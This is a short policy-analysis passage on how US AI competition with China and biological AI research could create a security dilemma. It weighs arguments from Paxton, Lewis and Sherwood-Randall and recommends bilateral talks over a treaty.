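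American politicians and company leaders talk about keeping China away from the most advanced AI, and some prominent people give AI a 10–25% chance of ending humanity. Chinese leaders who hear both messages might conclude that the United States wants a weapon, not just an economic lead. They might then suspect American biological research too, and start their own as a precaution. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each side's defences look like threats to the other.

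In the October 2024 memorandum, the White House wanted safeguards so that nobody would mistake secret tests of AI for weapons development. The Belfer Center's proposals could raise the same problem. They include a national institute that would build advanced biological AI and continuously study new threats, and the Chinese government might not see it as defensive.

The weakness of Paxton's argument is that it relies on a general theory of how rivals behave and cites no Chinese official or document as evidence that China's leaders see American AI this way. He also concedes that biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, so a frightened government might prefer to spend on missiles. Restraint does not always reassure a rival, either. After the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme that came to light only in the 1990s.

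Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, rejects the diplomatic remedy, calling proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". The existing biological weapons treaty supports some of that pessimism, since it has no inspectors and no way to verify that countries comply. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues take a middle position. They doubt that global rules will work but would still try for them, and would also hold talks with China about reducing the risks.

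Talks require less of the American and Chinese governments than a treaty, because each can learn from the other's explanations without having to trust its promises. American officials could begin by explaining the purpose of their secret biological tests of AI without giving the results. They could ask Chinese officials to do the same, since China's framework lists biological weapons knowledge among the dangers of AI.
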